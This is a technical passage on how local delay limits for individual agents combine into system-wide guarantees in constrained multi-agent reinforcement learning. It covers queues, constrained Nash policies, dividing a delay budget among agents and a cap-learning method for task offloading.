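$$M(\pi)\le F\big(W_1(\pi),\dots,W_N(\pi)\big),$$

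where $F$ is a known function that never falls when one of the local delays rises. If $W_i(\pi)\le D_i$ for every agent, then $M(\pi)\le F(D_1,\dots,D_N)$. The system therefore meets a limit $D$ whenever $F(D_1,\dots,D_N)\le D$.

The proof takes one line, but it assumes that all the local limits hold under the joint policy the agents actually run, and that $F$ is a valid bound for the way the delays combine. These assumptions often fail in practice.

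For some safety problems, the choice of $F$ is obvious. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) studies agents that must not collide, and defines the system's safe states as those that are safe for every agent, so the system is safe by definition if each agent stays within its own constraints. But delay is a quantity rather than a yes-or-no condition, so the right $F$ depends on how tasks move through the system.

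### Pooling the tasks of several agents

The simplest system measure is the mean delay over everybody's tasks. If agent $i$'s tasks arrive at rate $\alpha_i$, they make up a share $w_i=\alpha_i/\sum_j\alpha_j$ of the total, and

$$W_{\text{pool}}=\sum_i w_iW_i\le\max_i W_i .$$

The inequality holds because the shares sum to one, and replacing every $W_i$ with the largest cannot lower the weighted sum. For example, if one device sends 40 tasks a second with a mean delay of 12 milliseconds and another sends 10 with a mean of 20, the pooled mean is 13.6. When every agent meets the same limit $D$, the pooled mean stays within $D$ whatever the mix of traffic.

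When agents have different delay limits, the guarantee on the pooled mean depends on each agent's share of the tasks. Limits of 10 and 40 milliseconds guarantee a pooled mean of at most 25 milliseconds if the two agents send equally many tasks. If the second agent sends three quarters of them, the guarantee weakens to 32.5 milliseconds. An operator who can't predict the traffic can guarantee only the larger limit, 40 milliseconds.

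The share of late tasks combines across agents in the same way, because it is an average that counts each late task as one and every other task as zero. If at most 5% of each agent's tasks take more than 40 milliseconds, then at most 5% of all tasks do. But the agents must use the same threshold. If one agent's 5% limit applies at 40 milliseconds and another's at 80, the system has a 5% guarantee only at 80 milliseconds.

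### Averaging over periods

A monitoring program may compute the mean delay for each hour, or each batch of training data, and then average those means. The result can differ greatly from the mean over tasks. Suppose 90 tasks arrive in one period and take 10 milliseconds each, and 10 arrive in the next and take 1 millisecond each. The average of the two period means is $(10+1)/2=5.5$. The mean over tasks is $(900+10)/100=9.1$. The average of the period means is therefore within a 6-millisecond limit even though the mean over tasks is well above it.

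If $n_k$ is the number of tasks in period $k$ and $m_k$ is their mean delay, the two averages differ by a covariance:

$$\text{mean over tasks}=\text{mean over periods}+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_k,m_k)}{\overline{n}} .$$

In the example, the covariance is 180 and the mean number of tasks is 50, so the difference is 180/50 = 3.6. Queues tend to be slow when they are busy, so the covariance is usually positive and the average over periods is usually lower than the mean over tasks. If one of $K$ periods has nearly all the tasks and all the delay, the mean over tasks can approach $K$ times the average over periods.

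This error doesn't arise if every period meets the limit, because the mean over tasks is a weighted average of the period means. It also disappears if the learner sums each task's delay minus the limit before averaging, as the previous section's backlog charge does. With a limit of 6, the busy period adds $90\times4=360$ and the quiet one subtracts $10\times5=50$. The total is positive, so the Lagrange multiplier on delay correctly rises.

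### Stages in series

Suppose instead that each task passes through a phone, a base station and a server, each controlled by its own agent. The task's total delay is the sum of its delays at the three stages, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1+X_2+X_3]=\mathbb{E}[X_1]+\mathbb{E}[X_2]+\mathbb{E}[X_3].$$

Local limits of 5, 7 and 8 milliseconds therefore guarantee a mean end-to-end delay of at most 20 milliseconds. In general, the local limits must sum to at most the end-to-end limit $D$. How to divide $D$ among the stages is a separate problem, covered in the next section.

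Mean delays add up whether or not the stages are independent. For example, suppose two stages each have a delay of 0 or 10 milliseconds with equal chance. The total is 0, 10 or 20 milliseconds if the delays are independent, and 0 or 20 if they always match. The mean total is 10 milliseconds in both cases, but tasks that take 20 milliseconds are twice as common when the delays match.

The rule needs adjusting when tasks don't visit each stage exactly once. If a task visits stage $i$ on average $v_i$ times, its mean total delay is $\sum_i v_iW_i$, where $W_i$ is the mean delay per visit. For example, if a quarter of all attempts at the server fail and have to be repeated, a task visits the server $4/3$ times on average. The server's limit of 8 milliseconds per visit then allows 10.7 milliseconds per task, and the guarantee for the whole chain rises from 20 to 22.7 milliseconds.

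A stage can also meet its limit on average while delaying one route's tasks well beyond it. If 90% of the base station's tasks take 2 milliseconds there and the other 10%, all from one route, take 50, the mean is 6.8, within the limit of 7. Users on that route wait far longer than 20 milliseconds in total. Guaranteeing the delay on each route requires a separate limit for that route's tasks at every stage.

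### Percentiles across stages

Now suppose each of the three stages finishes its part on time for 95% of tasks. The chance that a task is late at one or more stages is at most the sum of the three chances of being late, 15%, so at least 85% of tasks are on time at every stage. This is the best guarantee possible without knowing how lateness at the stages is related, because a different 5% of tasks may be late at each. If lateness at one stage is independent of lateness at the others, the share on time at every stage is $0.95^3$, or 85.7%. If the same 5% of tasks are late at every stage, it is 95%.

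Adding up the percentile values themselves can produce a much larger error. Suppose each of three stages takes 1 millisecond for 95% of tasks and 100 milliseconds for the rest, with no task slow at more than one stage. The 95th percentile is 1 millisecond at every stage, so the sum is 3 milliseconds. But 15% of tasks take 102 milliseconds in total, so the end-to-end 95th percentile is 102 milliseconds.

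Local delay limits add up to a system-wide one if they divide both the total time and the allowed share of late tasks among the stages. For example, to finish 95% of tasks within 60 milliseconds across three stages, each stage could finish within 20 milliseconds for all but about 1.67% of its tasks. Then at most 5% of tasks are late at one or more stages, and the rest finish within 60 milliseconds.

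### Branches in parallel

Some tasks split into parallel branches and finish when the slowest branch does. Consider two independent branches, each of which takes 0 or 10 milliseconds with equal probability, for a mean of 5. The task takes 0 milliseconds if both branches do, which has probability one quarter, and otherwise takes 10, so its mean delay is 7.5. With ten such branches, the task's mean delay is 9.99 milliseconds, although each branch still averages 5.

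Dependence between the branches can make this worse. If exactly one of the two branches is slow each time, every task takes 10 milliseconds, which is the sum of the branch means. The mean task delay can't exceed that sum, because the largest of several nonnegative numbers is never more than their total. An operator who knows only the branch means therefore needs limits that sum to at most $D$, the same rule as for stages in series, even though the branches overlap in time.

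Knowing the spread of the delays can make the system-wide bound much tighter. The largest of $n$ numbers exceeds their average by at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ times their standard deviation. So if every branch has a mean delay of at most $m$ and a standard deviation of at most $s$, the slowest branch takes at most $m+s\sqrt{n-1}$ on average, however the delays depend on one another. For ten branches with a mean of 5 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, this bound is 8 milliseconds, compared with 50 from summing the means.

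Real systems combine the two patterns. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *TAMAS*, study teams of language-model agents that answer a query through a network of calls, where some calls need the output of others. If call $o$ takes time $t(o)$, the answer arrives after

$$T=\max_{p}\sum_{o\in p}t(o),$$

where $p$ runs over all chains of dependent calls. The money spent, by contrast, adds up over all calls. If every call had a hard deadline, one could put the deadlines in place of $t(o)$ and get a valid deadline for the answer. Means don't allow this. In the example with two branches, each chain has a mean of 5 milliseconds and the task has a mean of 7.5.

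The same formula affects how agents should learn. A uniform latency penalty gives the same signal to a call that delays the answer and to a parallel call that finishes early. Shi and colleagues multiply each call's latency penalty by the length of the longest chain through that call, divided by $T$. In a 10-second execution, a call whose longest chain takes 3 seconds gets 30% of the full penalty. Their system, which also stops work early when the first answers agree, cut latency by more than half on four benchmarks compared with other learned systems, with similar or better accuracy. It used a Lagrangian multiplier for a minimum average accuracy and included latency in the objective, so the result is evidence for weighting the penalty this way but doesn't show that such a system can meet a delay limit.

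### When the agents share a queue

All these rules take the local delays under the joint policy as given. In a shared queue, as the first section showed, those delays depend on everyone's traffic. Suppose an M/M/1 server handles 10 tasks a second in order of arrival, and two agents send it tasks at rates $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Both then see the same mean delay, in seconds:

$$W=\frac{1}{10-\alpha_1-\alpha_2}.$$

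An agent that sends 4 tasks a second has a mean delay of $1/6$, or 0.17 seconds, when it runs alone. When both agents send at this rate, the mean delay is $1/2$, or 0.5 seconds. Each agent therefore meets a limit of 0.25 seconds alone, but both exceed it when they run together. The pooled mean is still no more than the largest local mean, so the pooling rule does not cause the failure.

Training each agent alone makes the problem worse. An agent trained to send as many tasks as its delay limit of 0.25 seconds allows will learn to send 6 a second. Two such agents send 12 tasks a second to a server that can handle 10, so the queue grows forever.

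Together the agents meet the limit only if $\alpha_1+\alpha_2\le 6$, so agent 1 can send at most $6-\alpha_2$. If agent 2 sends 4, agent 1 may send 2. If agent 2 sends 7, the delay is at least $1/3$ of a second and agent 1 can't meet its limit at any positive rate. Testing each agent in isolation would be valid if no agent's action affected another agent's state (a condition covered in a later section). *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes this, and its agents interact only through their rewards. A shared queue violates the condition because each task lengthens the wait of those behind it.

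If each agent promises to keep its delay within 0.25 seconds only on condition that the other does the same, neither delay is guaranteed. Both delays could be 0.5 seconds without either agent breaking its promise, because neither condition is met. A better agreement limits something that each agent controls. If each sends at most 3 tasks a second, the total is at most 6 and both delays stay within 0.25 seconds.

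*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops this idea for strict safety rules written in a formal language for statements about events over time. Each agent gets a local obligation, and together the obligations imply the system-wide rule. An agent may assume that the others meet their obligations because the method certifies the whole set at once. The method then turns each obligation into a list of allowed actions, which the agent can apply during operation without a central controller.

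Fixed local permissions rule out some safe behaviour. The pairs of rates that meet the limit form a triangle, $\alpha_1+\alpha_2\le6$, but separate caps always form a rectangle. Caps of 3 and 3, for example, exclude rates of 5 and 1, which are safe and may be the best choice when agent 2 has little to do. The shielding paper makes the same point about team behaviour that is safe only through coordination, and has a learning algorithm choose among several sets of obligations to recover some of the excluded behaviour. In *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (2024), the same geometry makes computation harder. When agents' limits are linked, their allowed actions no longer form a product of separate sets, so the usual methods for solving games don't apply.

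Caps on long-run average rates are not enough either. Suppose both agents send 6 tasks a second for an hour and then none for an hour, so each averages 3 a second. During the busy hour, 12 tasks arrive each second and the server finishes 10, so the backlog reaches 7,200 tasks, which take another 12 minutes to clear. Ignoring random variation, the mean delay is 360 seconds, compared with 0.25 seconds under the formula for steady arrivals at the same average rate. A long-run limit on how often devices offload, like the one Fox and colleagues study, therefore doesn't bound delay unless something also controls when they offload.

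### Constrained Markov games and Nash policies

The general model for this situation is a constrained Markov game. Several agents act in one environment, each with its own reward, and the next state and the constraint costs may depend on everybody's actions. Costs of this kind give coupled constraints. Given the policies $\pi_{-i}$ of the others, agent $i$ can choose from the feasible set

$$\Pi_i^C(\pi_{-i})=\{\pi_i:\ (\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\text{ meets every limit}\}.$$

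A joint policy $\pi^*$ is a constrained Nash policy if it meets every limit and no agent can gain by changing its own policy within its feasible set. In symbols, if $R_i$ is agent $i$'s reward,

$$R_i(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})\le R_i(\pi^*)\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \pi_i\in\Pi_i^C(\pi^*_{-i}).$$

Some papers call this a generalised Nash equilibrium, and *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025) confirms that the two terms mean the same thing.

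For delay limits, the definition is useful because it requires the limits to hold under the joint policy, so an operator who has a constrained Nash policy can apply the combination rules directly. The rest of the definition makes the policy stable against selfish changes, as long as agents respect the limits. It does not protect anyone from an agent that ignores the limits, and it no longer applies when a new agent joins or the traffic changes. In *Robust Constrained Markov Games*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) seek equilibria that stay feasible when the environment's transition probabilities are uncertain. They find the exact problem intractable and solve a relaxed version.

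A constrained Nash policy can also be a poor one. In the shared queue, suppose each agent's reward is the number of tasks it sends and both must respect the delay limit of 0.25 seconds. Any rates that add up to 6 form an equilibrium, because neither agent can send more without breaking the limit. If agent 1's tasks are worth 2 units each and agent 2's are worth 1, the equilibrium where agent 1 sends 5.9 tasks a second and agent 2 sends 0.1 yields 11.9 units a second, while the equilibrium with those rates swapped yields 6.1.

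*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for finding such policies in potential games. In these games, a shared function called the potential changes by the same amount as an agent's reward whenever only that agent changes its policy. In the queue example, the potential is $2\alpha_1+\alpha_2$. The agents start from a joint policy that meets the limits. In each round, every agent solves a single-agent constrained problem to find its best feasible policy while the others keep theirs fixed. The agent with the most to gain then switches. Each switch raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon/2$. With $n$ agents, runs of $H$ steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, the potential can't rise by more than $nH$ in total, so the process ends within $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds. No agent can then gain more than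 $\varepsilon$ by a feasible change.

The feasible start matters because agents that begin outside the limits may get stuck there. The start also influences which equilibrium they reach. If the agents in the queue start at rates of 0.1 and 5.9, neither can improve, so the algorithm stops at once with about half the best attainable value. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss the policy that maximises the potential. In one of their experiments, two agents crossed a small grid and had to keep the expected number of collisions at or below 0.1. They started with no collisions and ended at the limit, with a collision probability of 0.1. The guarantees cover runs of fixed length and, the researchers say, extend easily to discounted sums, but they don't cover long-run averages.

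When the agents must also learn how the environment behaves, Alatur and colleagues assume a strong form of Slater's condition, in which each agent can satisfy the constraint with room to spare whatever the others do. The shared queue doesn't meet this condition if agent 2 can send 7 tasks a second. If the server accepts at most 5 tasks a second from each agent, the condition holds, since either agent can keep the total below 6 by sending less than 1.

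### Whose limits must an agent respect?

The definition above requires each agent to respect every limit, including those that protect others. In much of the literature, each agent instead has its own limits. *DePAint* (Hassan, Wadith and colleagues, 2023), for example, lets each agent keep its rewards and limits private, although both depend on all the agents' actions. *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu) describes individual limits as the usual setting in earlier work and studies a single shared constraint instead.

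For selfish agents, this difference can determine whether a stable outcome exists. Suppose agent 1 needs a mean delay of at most 0.25 seconds, agent 2 tolerates up to 0.5, and each must send at least 1 task a second. Both limits hold only if the agents send at most 6 tasks a second in total. But agent 2 cares only about its own limit, which allows a total of 8, so it gains by sending more whenever both limits hold. Therefore, no joint policy that meets both limits is stable.

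Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025) prove the same point with a simpler game in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*. Two players each choose an effort between 0 and 1, and both prefer less effort. Each player's constraint requires an effort of at least 0.5 from the *other* player. A player can therefore cut its own effort to zero without breaking its own constraint, so no feasible pair of efforts is stable. If both players must respect both constraints, efforts of 0.5 and 0.5 are stable.

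In 1952 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that equilibria exist with separate constraints, assuming that each player always has some feasible response. Jordan and Kamgarpour point out that this assumption often fails, because violations by some players can leave others with no way to comply. Agent 1 is in this position when agent 2 sends 7 tasks a second. For shared constraints, Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that equilibria exist without Debreu's assumption. They require that some point is feasible, that rewards and constraints are concave in each player's own strategy, and that, wherever constraints bind, each player can loosen all of them at once. Their theorem covers games played once, and they leave Markov games to future work.

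Agents that share one objective avoid the problem of existence because they face a single constrained optimisation. Hassan and colleagues maximise the average of the agents' rewards subject to everyone's limits, so an agent has no reason to gain at a teammate's expense. An agent that earns only its own reward can have such a reason. Penalising its own delay doesn't remove that incentive, because the penalty doesn't cover the delay it causes to others.

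Finding an equilibrium is difficult even when one exists. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, note that computing a Nash equilibrium of a constrained Markov game is PPAD-complete, meaning no fast algorithm is known. Even finding a feasible point can be NP-hard with two players. Jordan and Kamgarpour therefore start from a feasible point and add a term to each player's reward that falls without bound as the remaining slack shrinks to zero. In their test, five players routed traffic over a network with capacity limits on two links. The players adjusted their flows simultaneously without communicating and stayed within both limits throughout.

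In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, each agent has its own multipliers and its own limits, which depend on the actions of all agents. The agents repeatedly solve the game with the current multipliers, then adjust them according to the violations they observe. The resulting equilibrium is feasible, but its policies keep changing over time, so the operator does not get one fixed joint policy to deploy. Das and Eksin note that most results in multi-agent learning still concern games without constraints.

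### What a system-wide average can hide

Meeting a system-wide limit doesn't guarantee that each agent meets it, either. The first section's two devices had a pooled mean of 20 milliseconds, but their individual means were 10 and 30. A pooled limit $D$ implies only that $W_i\le D/w_i$, because the other delays can't be negative. Under a 20-millisecond limit, an agent with 1% of the traffic could therefore have a mean of up to 2,000 milliseconds.

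When it saves resources, an optimiser will meet a pooled limit on average delay by serving some devices more slowly than others. Suppose two devices have equal traffic, and each can serve a task in either 1 slot or 5. Fast service uses 3 units of energy on the first device and 2 on the second, while slow service uses 1 unit on either. Under a pooled limit of 3 slots, the lowest-energy solution is for the first device always to be slow and the second always fast, which uses an average of 1.5 units per task. If each device must meet the 3-slot limit itself, both serve half their tasks at each speed, and the average rises to 1.75. The pooled limit saves energy by making the first device's users wait five times as long as the second's.

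If a system-wide limit keeps the mean task delay at or below $D$, the mean delay of any stage or branch that every task passes through is also at most $D$, because no stage or branch can take longer than the whole task.

The table gives the conditions for a system limit $D$. Under a percentile limit, at most a share $\delta$ of tasks may take longer than $x$.

| System measure | Local condition that suffices when all agents run together | What breaks it |
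|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tasks | Every agent's mean is at most $D$ | Averaging period means; local limits above $D$ combined with a shift in traffic |
| Share of all tasks that take longer than $x$ | At most a share $\delta$ of each agent's tasks take longer than $x$ | Different thresholds for different agents |
| Mean total over stages in series | Limits, each multiplied by visits per task, sum to at most $D$ | Uncounted repeat visits; a stage average that hides a slow route |
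| Percentile of the total over stages | Time thresholds sum to at most $x$ and late shares sum to at most $\delta$ | Adding the stages' 95th percentiles and calling the sum a 95th percentile |
| Mean time until the last parallel branch finishes | Branch limits sum to at most $D$, or a limit on spread gives a tighter bound | Using the largest branch mean |
| Mean delay in a shared M/M/1 queue with service rate $\mu$ | Caps on steady sending rates sum to at most $\mu-1/D$ | Tests in isolation; bursts that coincide; new agents |

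## How should a system-wide delay budget be divided among agents?

Suppose every task passes through device A and then device B, and their mean delays may sum to at most 4 slots. Device A is the fast-or-slow device from earlier, which uses 3 units of energy to serve a task in 1 slot and 1 unit to serve it in 5. Device B is the same except that it uses 9 units for fast service. By the rule for stages in series, any two local limits that sum to 4 keep the total delay within the budget, but some pairs use more energy than others.

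For delay limits $D_A$ and $D_B$ between 1 and 5 slots, A needs at least $3.5-D_A/2$ units per task and B needs at least $11-2D_B$. Equal limits of 2 slots therefore require $2.5+7=9.5$ units, while limits of 1 slot for A and 3 for B require $3+5=8$.

The local multipliers show which way to move the budget. At equal limits, A's multiplier is 0.5 and B's is 2. Moving one slot of delay from A to B makes A use 0.5 more units of energy and B use 2 fewer, for a net saving of 1.5 units. The transfers have to stop when A's limit reaches 1 slot, because A can't serve tasks any faster.

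### The equal-price rule

For any number of agents, let $E_i(D_i)$ be the least energy that agent $i$ needs to keep its mean delay within $D_i$. The operator wants to minimise $\sum_i E_i(D_i)$ while the limits sum to at most $D$. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is the energy that agent $i$ saves per unit of extra delay, so moving a small amount $\delta$ of budget from agent $j$ to agent $i$ changes total energy by about

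$$\delta\,(\lambda_j-\lambda_i).$$

Shifting delay budget from agent $j$ to agent $i$ saves energy if $\lambda_i$ is larger than $\lambda_j$. The operator should therefore keep shifting budget towards the agents with higher multipliers until all multipliers are equal, except where an agent is at a bound and can't give up any more. Device A ends at such a bound, so its saving from extra delay stays at 0.5 while B's stays at 2.

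An agent at its bound can also have a misleading multiplier. When A's limit is 1 slot, A always chooses fast service at any multiplier of 0.5 or more. If the multiplier overshoots to 3 during training, it stays there because A's delay exactly equals its limit. An operator who compared it with B's multiplier of 2 would move budget back to A and lose 1.5 units per slot. It is safer to loosen A's limit slightly and measure how much energy A saves.

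Checking small moves is enough only if each $E_i$ is convex. It is convex when agents can randomise, for the same reason that the best reward $P(D)$ was concave in the single-agent case. If A and B had to treat all tasks alike, each would have a delay of either 1 or 5 slots. Both devices would then need fast service to meet the total limit of 4, and together they would use 12 units instead of 8.

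Network operators face this problem when providers sell a few fixed levels of service. Lorenz, Orda and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient QoS Partition and Routing of Unicast and Multicast*, describe a voice call that crosses three providers' links and tolerates 120 milliseconds of delay. Buying the middle level of service on every link costs 10 units and gives a delay of exactly 120 milliseconds. Buying the best level on the first and last links and the cheapest on the middle one costs 7 units and gives a delay of 100 milliseconds. Efficient exact methods exist for convex costs, but for arbitrary whole-number costs, choosing a route and dividing its delay is NP-complete, so Lorenz and colleagues develop approximations.

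The equal-price rule describes the best division once every agent has learned its best policy. During training, unequal treatment may work better. In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and Li (2026) let agents under a common multiplier learn unequal shares of its penalty. In simulations with 3 to 400 agents, this improved average welfare by up to 29% over uniform penalties and agent-specific multipliers. Their limits applied to total costs, not delay.

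### How much a good division saves

Equal limits are easy to set, so an operator may reasonably ask whether any other division is worth the trouble. Cho, Girard and Rosenberg report in *On Optimal End-to-End QoS Budget Partitioning in Network Dimensioning* that earlier studies of networks gave conflicting answers. They calculated the saving over equal limits for a network in which many local links feed a single backbone link, which then branches into local links again. Every path crosses one local link, the backbone and another local link, and its mean packet delay must stay within a limit.

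For an M/M/1 queue, the capacity needed to keep mean delay at $d$ is the capacity that the traffic needs anyway plus an amount proportional to $1/d$. With equal capacity costs, the price of delay on a link is then proportional to $1/d^2$. If $n$ paths share the backbone, each slot of delay there uses up a slot of all $n$ budgets. The backbone's price should therefore equal the sum of the $n$ paths' prices:

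$$\frac{1}{d_{\text{backbone}}^2}=\frac{n}{d_{\text{local}}^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d_{\text{local}}=\sqrt n\;d_{\text{backbone}}.$$

With 20 paths and a limit of 1 millisecond, the best division allows 0.10 milliseconds on the backbone and 0.45 on each local link, instead of 0.33 everywhere. This division reduces total capacity by about 14%. The saving reached 20% in the cases Cho and colleagues tried, but stayed below 10% with only five paths. For a small system whose agents have similar costs, equal limits may be good enough.

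Dividing the budget carefully matters more when agents differ more. In *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Boutilier and Lu divided an advertising budget among 1,000 simulated customers, each with a separate decision process. Their method first computes how much each process would earn at every possible budget, then allocates money in small amounts, each to the process with the highest return per unit. This greedy allocation is optimal because every process has diminishing returns. At a budget of 5,000, it earned 53,178, compared with 47,142 for an equal split. But the method keeps spending within the budget only in expectation, and in a separate test total spending exceeded the budget in 13 of 30 runs.

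### Dividing delay without knowing the costs

Boutilier and Lu can compute each process's returns because they have a model of it. The controller of a mobile network usually can't do this. A connection crosses a radio network, a transport network and a core network, each with its own control program whose workings the central controller can't inspect. In an example from *Odin* (Cheng, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2025), the controller has to keep total latency within 100 milliseconds. It sets targets of 10 milliseconds for the radio network, 60 for transport and 30 for the core. These sum to 100, but the radio network can't get below 53 milliseconds, so the total comes to 143. Targets of 60, 38 and 2 are all feasible and meet the limit.

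After each round, Odin uses reports to update its estimates of each network's latency and cost, along with the uncertainty in those estimates. It then chooses the targets with the lowest cost, assuming that latency and cost are as low as the data plausibly allow. This optimism leads it to try promising divisions that it has little data on. In tests based on measurements from three laboratory networks, Odin gave the radio network 56% of a 30-millisecond budget when the channel was bad and 38% when it was good. A variant that received only total latency and total cost chose similar divisions in both cases. The controller therefore needs feedback from each agent as well as system-wide measurements.

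When requests arrive one after another, each division of the delay budget also affects what the system can accept later. If the controller keeps demanding very short delays from the radio network, it can exhaust radio capacity while the other networks still have plenty. The method in *Contextual Bandit-Based Decomposition of Network Slice Requirements under Cumulative Resource Budget Constraints* (Kobayashi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) therefore raises the penalty on any resource that becomes scarce. It earned more on average than their earlier method in all 12 combinations of network layout and bottleneck that they simulated. Their performance guarantees assume that a network's response to a target doesn't depend on its remaining capacity. The simulations dropped that assumption, so they are evidence that the method can work even when the guarantees don't apply.

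### Learning caps for a shared server

On a shared server, loosening one device's limit slows the others down, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that changing one agent's limit doesn't affect the other agents' costs. The method of Fox and colleagues accounts for this effect in the offloading problem described at the start. It caps offloading, and includes delay only in the objective, as a congestion cost for each device that offloads.

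Let $\kappa(n)$ be that cost when $n$ devices offload in the same step. It rises with $n$, and $\kappa(1)=0$ because there is no congestion when a device offloads alone. Each device also has a cost $u_i(s_i)$ that depends on its own state. Together, the devices should minimise the discounted sum of all these costs. They can't do so separately, because the cost of offloading depends on how many other devices offload in that step.

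Fox and colleagues remove this dependence with an approximation. If device $j$ may offload in a share $\theta_j$ of steps, the other devices assume that it does so exactly that often. Device $i$ then expects $\theta_{-i}=\sum_{j\ne i}\theta_j$ others at the server whenever it offloads, and trains on the cost

$$u_i(s_i)+\mathbf 1[a_i=\text{offload}]\;\kappa(1+\theta_{-i}).$$

While the caps stay fixed, the other devices affect this cost only through a constant, so each device has an ordinary single-agent problem with one constraint. The method solves these problems and adjusts the caps in three nested loops:

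```
start with a cap θ_i for every device
repeat:                                             (slowest)
    for every device i, separately:
        repeat:                                     (intermediate)
            repeat many times:                      (fastest)
                improve the policy on its cost,
                plus λ_i whenever it offloads
            λ_i = max(0, λ_i + η (offloading rate − θ_i))
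    estimate how total cost changes with each cap
    move every cap in the direction that lowers total cost
```

The two inner loops are the price update from the single-agent case, with offloading in place of delay. The outer loop divides access to the server. Let $\hat J_i$ be device $i$'s lowest cost under the current caps, and $\hat J$ the sum over all devices. Raising $\theta_i$ affects device $i$ directly and every other device through the crowd that it expects, so by the chain rule

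$$\frac{\partial \hat J}{\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial \hat J_i}{\partial\theta_i}+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\partial \hat J_j}{\partial\theta_{-j}} .$$

Device $i$ can estimate its contributions to these formulas by solving its own problem three times: at the current caps, with its own cap slightly higher, and with the others' total slightly higher. This number doesn't grow with the number of devices. For 50 devices, one update of the caps takes 150 solutions, compared with 2,550 for changing each cap in turn and solving every device's problem again.

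Fox and colleagues also derive the two parts of the gradient exactly. With costs measured per step, they give

$$\frac{\partial \hat J}{\partial\theta_i}=-\frac{\lambda_i^*}{M}+\sum_{j\ne i}\theta_j\,\kappa'(1+\theta_{-j}),$$

where $M$ is the constraint cost of always offloading, which is 1 if the caps are frequencies. The first term is what device $i$ gains from a looser cap. The second is the harm to the others, since device $j$ offloads in a share $\theta_j$ of steps and pays more each time.

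At the best caps, a device's gain from a slightly higher cap equals the harm to the other devices, unless its cap is at a bound. Suppose ten devices have caps of 0.1 and $\kappa(n)=n-1$. Raising one device's cap harms the other nine by $9\times0.1=0.9$ per unit of offloading frequency, so its cap should rise only if its multiplier exceeds 0.9. In a large system with this linear $\kappa$, the harm is nearly the same whichever device's cap is raised, so the multipliers are again nearly equal at the best caps. Here the outer loop also chooses the total amount of offloading to allow, which was fixed in advance in the example with devices A and B.

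With suitable step sizes, the caps converge to values that no small change can improve, though a distant set of caps may be better. The proof applies to the approximate cost, so its usefulness depends on how closely that cost matches the real one.

### The error from replacing the crowd by its average

If $\kappa$ is linear, the average congestion cost equals the cost at the average crowd size, and Fox and colleagues prove that the approximation is exact. With the right caps, the separately trained policies then form an optimal joint policy.

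A convex $\kappa$ makes the real average higher than the approximation, because large crowds cost disproportionately more. The real average can't exceed the height of the straight line from $\kappa(1)=0$ to $\kappa(N)$ at the average crowd, where $N$ is the number of devices. Summing the gap between line and curve over devices and steps gives the error bound

$$|J-\hat J|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i\theta_i\left(\frac{\theta_{-i}}{N-1}\,\kappa(N)-\kappa(1+\theta_{-i})\right).$$

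For a concave $\kappa$, the line lies below the curve, so the two terms in the bracket must swap places. The published formula leaves out this swap and gives a negative bound in that case.

The error can be serious even when it is well below the bound. Suppose ten devices each offload independently in 10% of steps, with $\kappa(n)=(n-1)^2$. When one device offloads, an average of 0.9 others do too, so the approximate cost is $0.9^2=0.81$. The real cost is the average of the squared number of others, which is 1.62. The devices therefore train on only half the real congestion cost, even though the error of 0.81 per offload is a ninth of the 7.29 that the bound allows. The outer loop also underestimates the harm from a looser cap by nearly a third, so it will tend to set the caps too high.

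### Results in small simulated systems

Fox and colleagues tested the method on simulated devices that process batches of data. A device's cost grows with the time since it last finished a batch. Processing locally drains a battery that recharges at random, while offloading avoids this but incurs the congestion cost. Each device has only about 240 states, few enough for Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of every action in every state.

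They compared their method with two others, using the same number of policy-learning steps for all three. In independent Q-learning, each device learns from its own costs without a cap. MAPPO trains neural-network policies with a central critic. The caps started at zero, so no device could offload at first, and the outer loop updated them five times. The systems had up to 50 devices, and each result is an average over 15 randomly generated environments.

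Devices with caps outperformed independent Q-learners at every system size. Without caps, devices quickly learned to offload too often, and in the larger systems they did worse than if they had never offloaded. Both methods learn with the same kind of table, so the gap in performance is good evidence that the caps helped. Giving the independent learners a common reward helped little.

The comparison with MAPPO is harder to interpret. MAPPO was competitive in small systems but deteriorated quickly as devices were added. Fox and colleagues report that with ten devices it reached comparable performance after 10 million learning steps, about six times the original number. In an appendix, however, they report that their own method stayed ahead at every size even after this longer training. Either way, MAPPO needed far more data. Some of that disadvantage may come from using neural networks on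 a problem small enough to solve with a table. Fox and colleagues chose tables for the independent learners because larger networks tended to overfit in these environments.

In further tests, starting from caps close to the final ones sped up early learning but led to almost the same result. A linear program that solved small cases exactly confirmed the gradient formula. This suggests that the method could read the gradient from the multipliers and solve each device's problem once per update instead of three times. Fox and colleagues haven't yet tested this with learned multipliers, which may be inaccurate.

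Fox and colleagues presented the work at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop and describe the experiments as a proof of concept in toy environments. The results support learning caps as a way to coordinate devices but don't establish that a real network would meet a delay limit.

### From offloading caps to delay

An operator using this method first needs to check what the caps mean, because $\theta_i$ limits a discounted sum of offloads in each device's constraint, but the congestion formula treats it as a frequency. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.95, offloading at every step gives a sum of 20. A cap of 1 on the sum therefore allows offloading in 5% of steps, rather than in every step as it would if the cap were a frequency. Multiplying the sum by 0.05 puts both quantities on the same scale, though early steps still count for more. Fox and colleagues say their framework can in principle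 use a long-run average instead of a discounted sum.

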